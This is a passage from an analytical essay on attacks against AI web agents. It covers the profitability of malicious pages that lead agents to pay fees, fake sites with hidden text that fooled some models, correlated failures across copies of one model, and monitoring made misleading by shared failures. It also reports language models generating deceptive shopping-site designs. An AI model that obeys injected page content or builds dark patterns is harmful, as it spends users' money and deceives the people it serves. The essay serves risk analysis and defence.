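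The table below uses the $3 fee and assumes that the page costs $100 to make and promote. The 15% success rate comes from Zscaler's test, assuming every model is equally popular. The other inputs are invented.

| Agents that open the page | Success rate | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | $45 | −$55 |
| 100 | 0.5% | $1.50 | −$98.50 |
| 10,000 | 15% | $4,500 | $4,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | $150 | $50 |

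Wider use of agents makes attacks more profitable, so attackers plant more of them and exposure rises. Better models have the opposite effect. In this example, a 30-fold improvement in the models doesn't offset a 100-fold increase in visits, and the scam still makes money. Agent use has been growing quickly. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which user-triggered crawling grew more than 15-fold during 2025. If visits to a malicious page grew as much, its success rate would have to fall by the same factor just to keep the attacker's revenue constant.

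A safer model can therefore reduce harm both by falling for fewer of the attacks it meets and by giving attackers less reason to plant them. The second benefit depends on how vulnerable most agents are, because a single safer agent among millions of vulnerable ones would still meet just as many malicious pages.

Exposure can also rise without any change in prevalence. The fake documentation adds only one page to a crawl's count, but if it ranks first for the library's name, it could reach nearly every agent that searches for that library.

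Making a model more resistant raises the attacker's costs, but perhaps not by enough. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that cut attack success rates by a factor of about ten. The average cost of finding each successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, excluding what an attacker would spend on failed attacks. Twelve payments of $3 would cover the $34.90, and an attack that works on a popular model can be worth far more.

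Agents that trade on financial markets are an extreme case, because they may all read the same news feed. In a simulation for *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), one false news item caused about $16,000 of trades per agent. An attacker would spend less than a cent to write the item with a language model, and reaching more agents would cost nothing extra.

### When thousands of agents fail together

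Many users run the same model, so a page that misleads one agent may mislead thousands on the same day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes widely used models as single points of failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one malicious prompt could trigger every agent in a system at once.

For example, suppose that 1,000 agents a day open a malicious page, that every agent on a given day opens the same page, and that a new page replaces it the next day. Susceptibility is 1%, so the average is ten harms a day. The worst day depends on how failures are shared:

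| How agents fail | Average harms per day | Days with any harm, per year | Typical worst day of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails independently | 10 | Nearly all | About 20 |
| Ten equally common models, and all copies of a model fail together | 10 | About 35 | 200 |
| One model, and all copies fail together | 10 | About 4 | 1,000 |

An operator with a limit of ten harms a day would stay within it on average in all three cases. But a bank or a support team that can handle 20 incidents a day couldn't handle 1,000.

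Shared failures also make monitoring misleading. In the last row, there is a 74% chance that 30 days will pass without any harm (0.99³⁰). The operator would then have a record of 30,000 clean encounters, and the rule of three would put susceptibility below 0.01%, when it is really 1%. The agents would have seen only 30 different pages, so the correct sample size is 30, which gives an upper bound of about 10%.

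Real agents are probably somewhere between the first and last rows. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation between failures at nearly one for agents that share a base model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that AI companies offer several model families that fail in different ways.

Zscaler's tests show some of this variety. Zscaler also found a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text calling the site authoritative. All 26 models recognized the fake when they also saw the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was shown with other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was shown alone. Neither model was among the four that paid the $3 fee.

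Agents may become less varied as models improve, however. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Nobody has shown this for web agents. Agent use is also concentrated, with Meta's Muse making 59% of the agent requests in HUMAN Security's October data. A page that worked on every copy of Muse could therefore mislead most of the agents that opened it.

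One advantage of a shared model is that the developer can fix every copy at once, but someone has to notice the problem first. In one of the *SecPO* tests, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 attacks that still succeeded, so the user might have seen nothing wrong.

### Deceptive designs that nobody intended

Dark patterns could become more common without any attacker, because language models produce them when they write web pages. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four models from 2025 to write the code for 15 common parts of a shopping site, such as a cart, a deals banner and a membership sign-up form. Four designers checked the 1,080 results and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% and two or more in 30.6%.

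Adding business goals to the instructions, such as more sales and larger orders, raised the share with a deceptive design by 15.8 percentage points over a neutral request. Adding principles of user-friendly design lowered it by only 5.8 points. In a second study of 216 components, the most effective way to reduce deceptive designs was to put human values into the model's general instructions. A shop owner is more likely to ask for higher sales than for user-friendly design or human values.

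The 55.8% can't replace the 11% of shops from *Dark Patterns at Scale* because it is a share of components and is based on a broader definition. Developers may also change the code before they publish it, and newer models may behave differently.

The effect on agents depends on the type of design. The most common strategies included using color to draw attention to one option and hiding essential information. In *SusBench*, agents almost never fell for visually favored buttons, but they missed hidden information at least 85% of the time. More than 30 of the generated components also gave the user no way to go back. One was a shopping cart where an agent that added the wrong shoes couldn't remove them or reduce the quantity.
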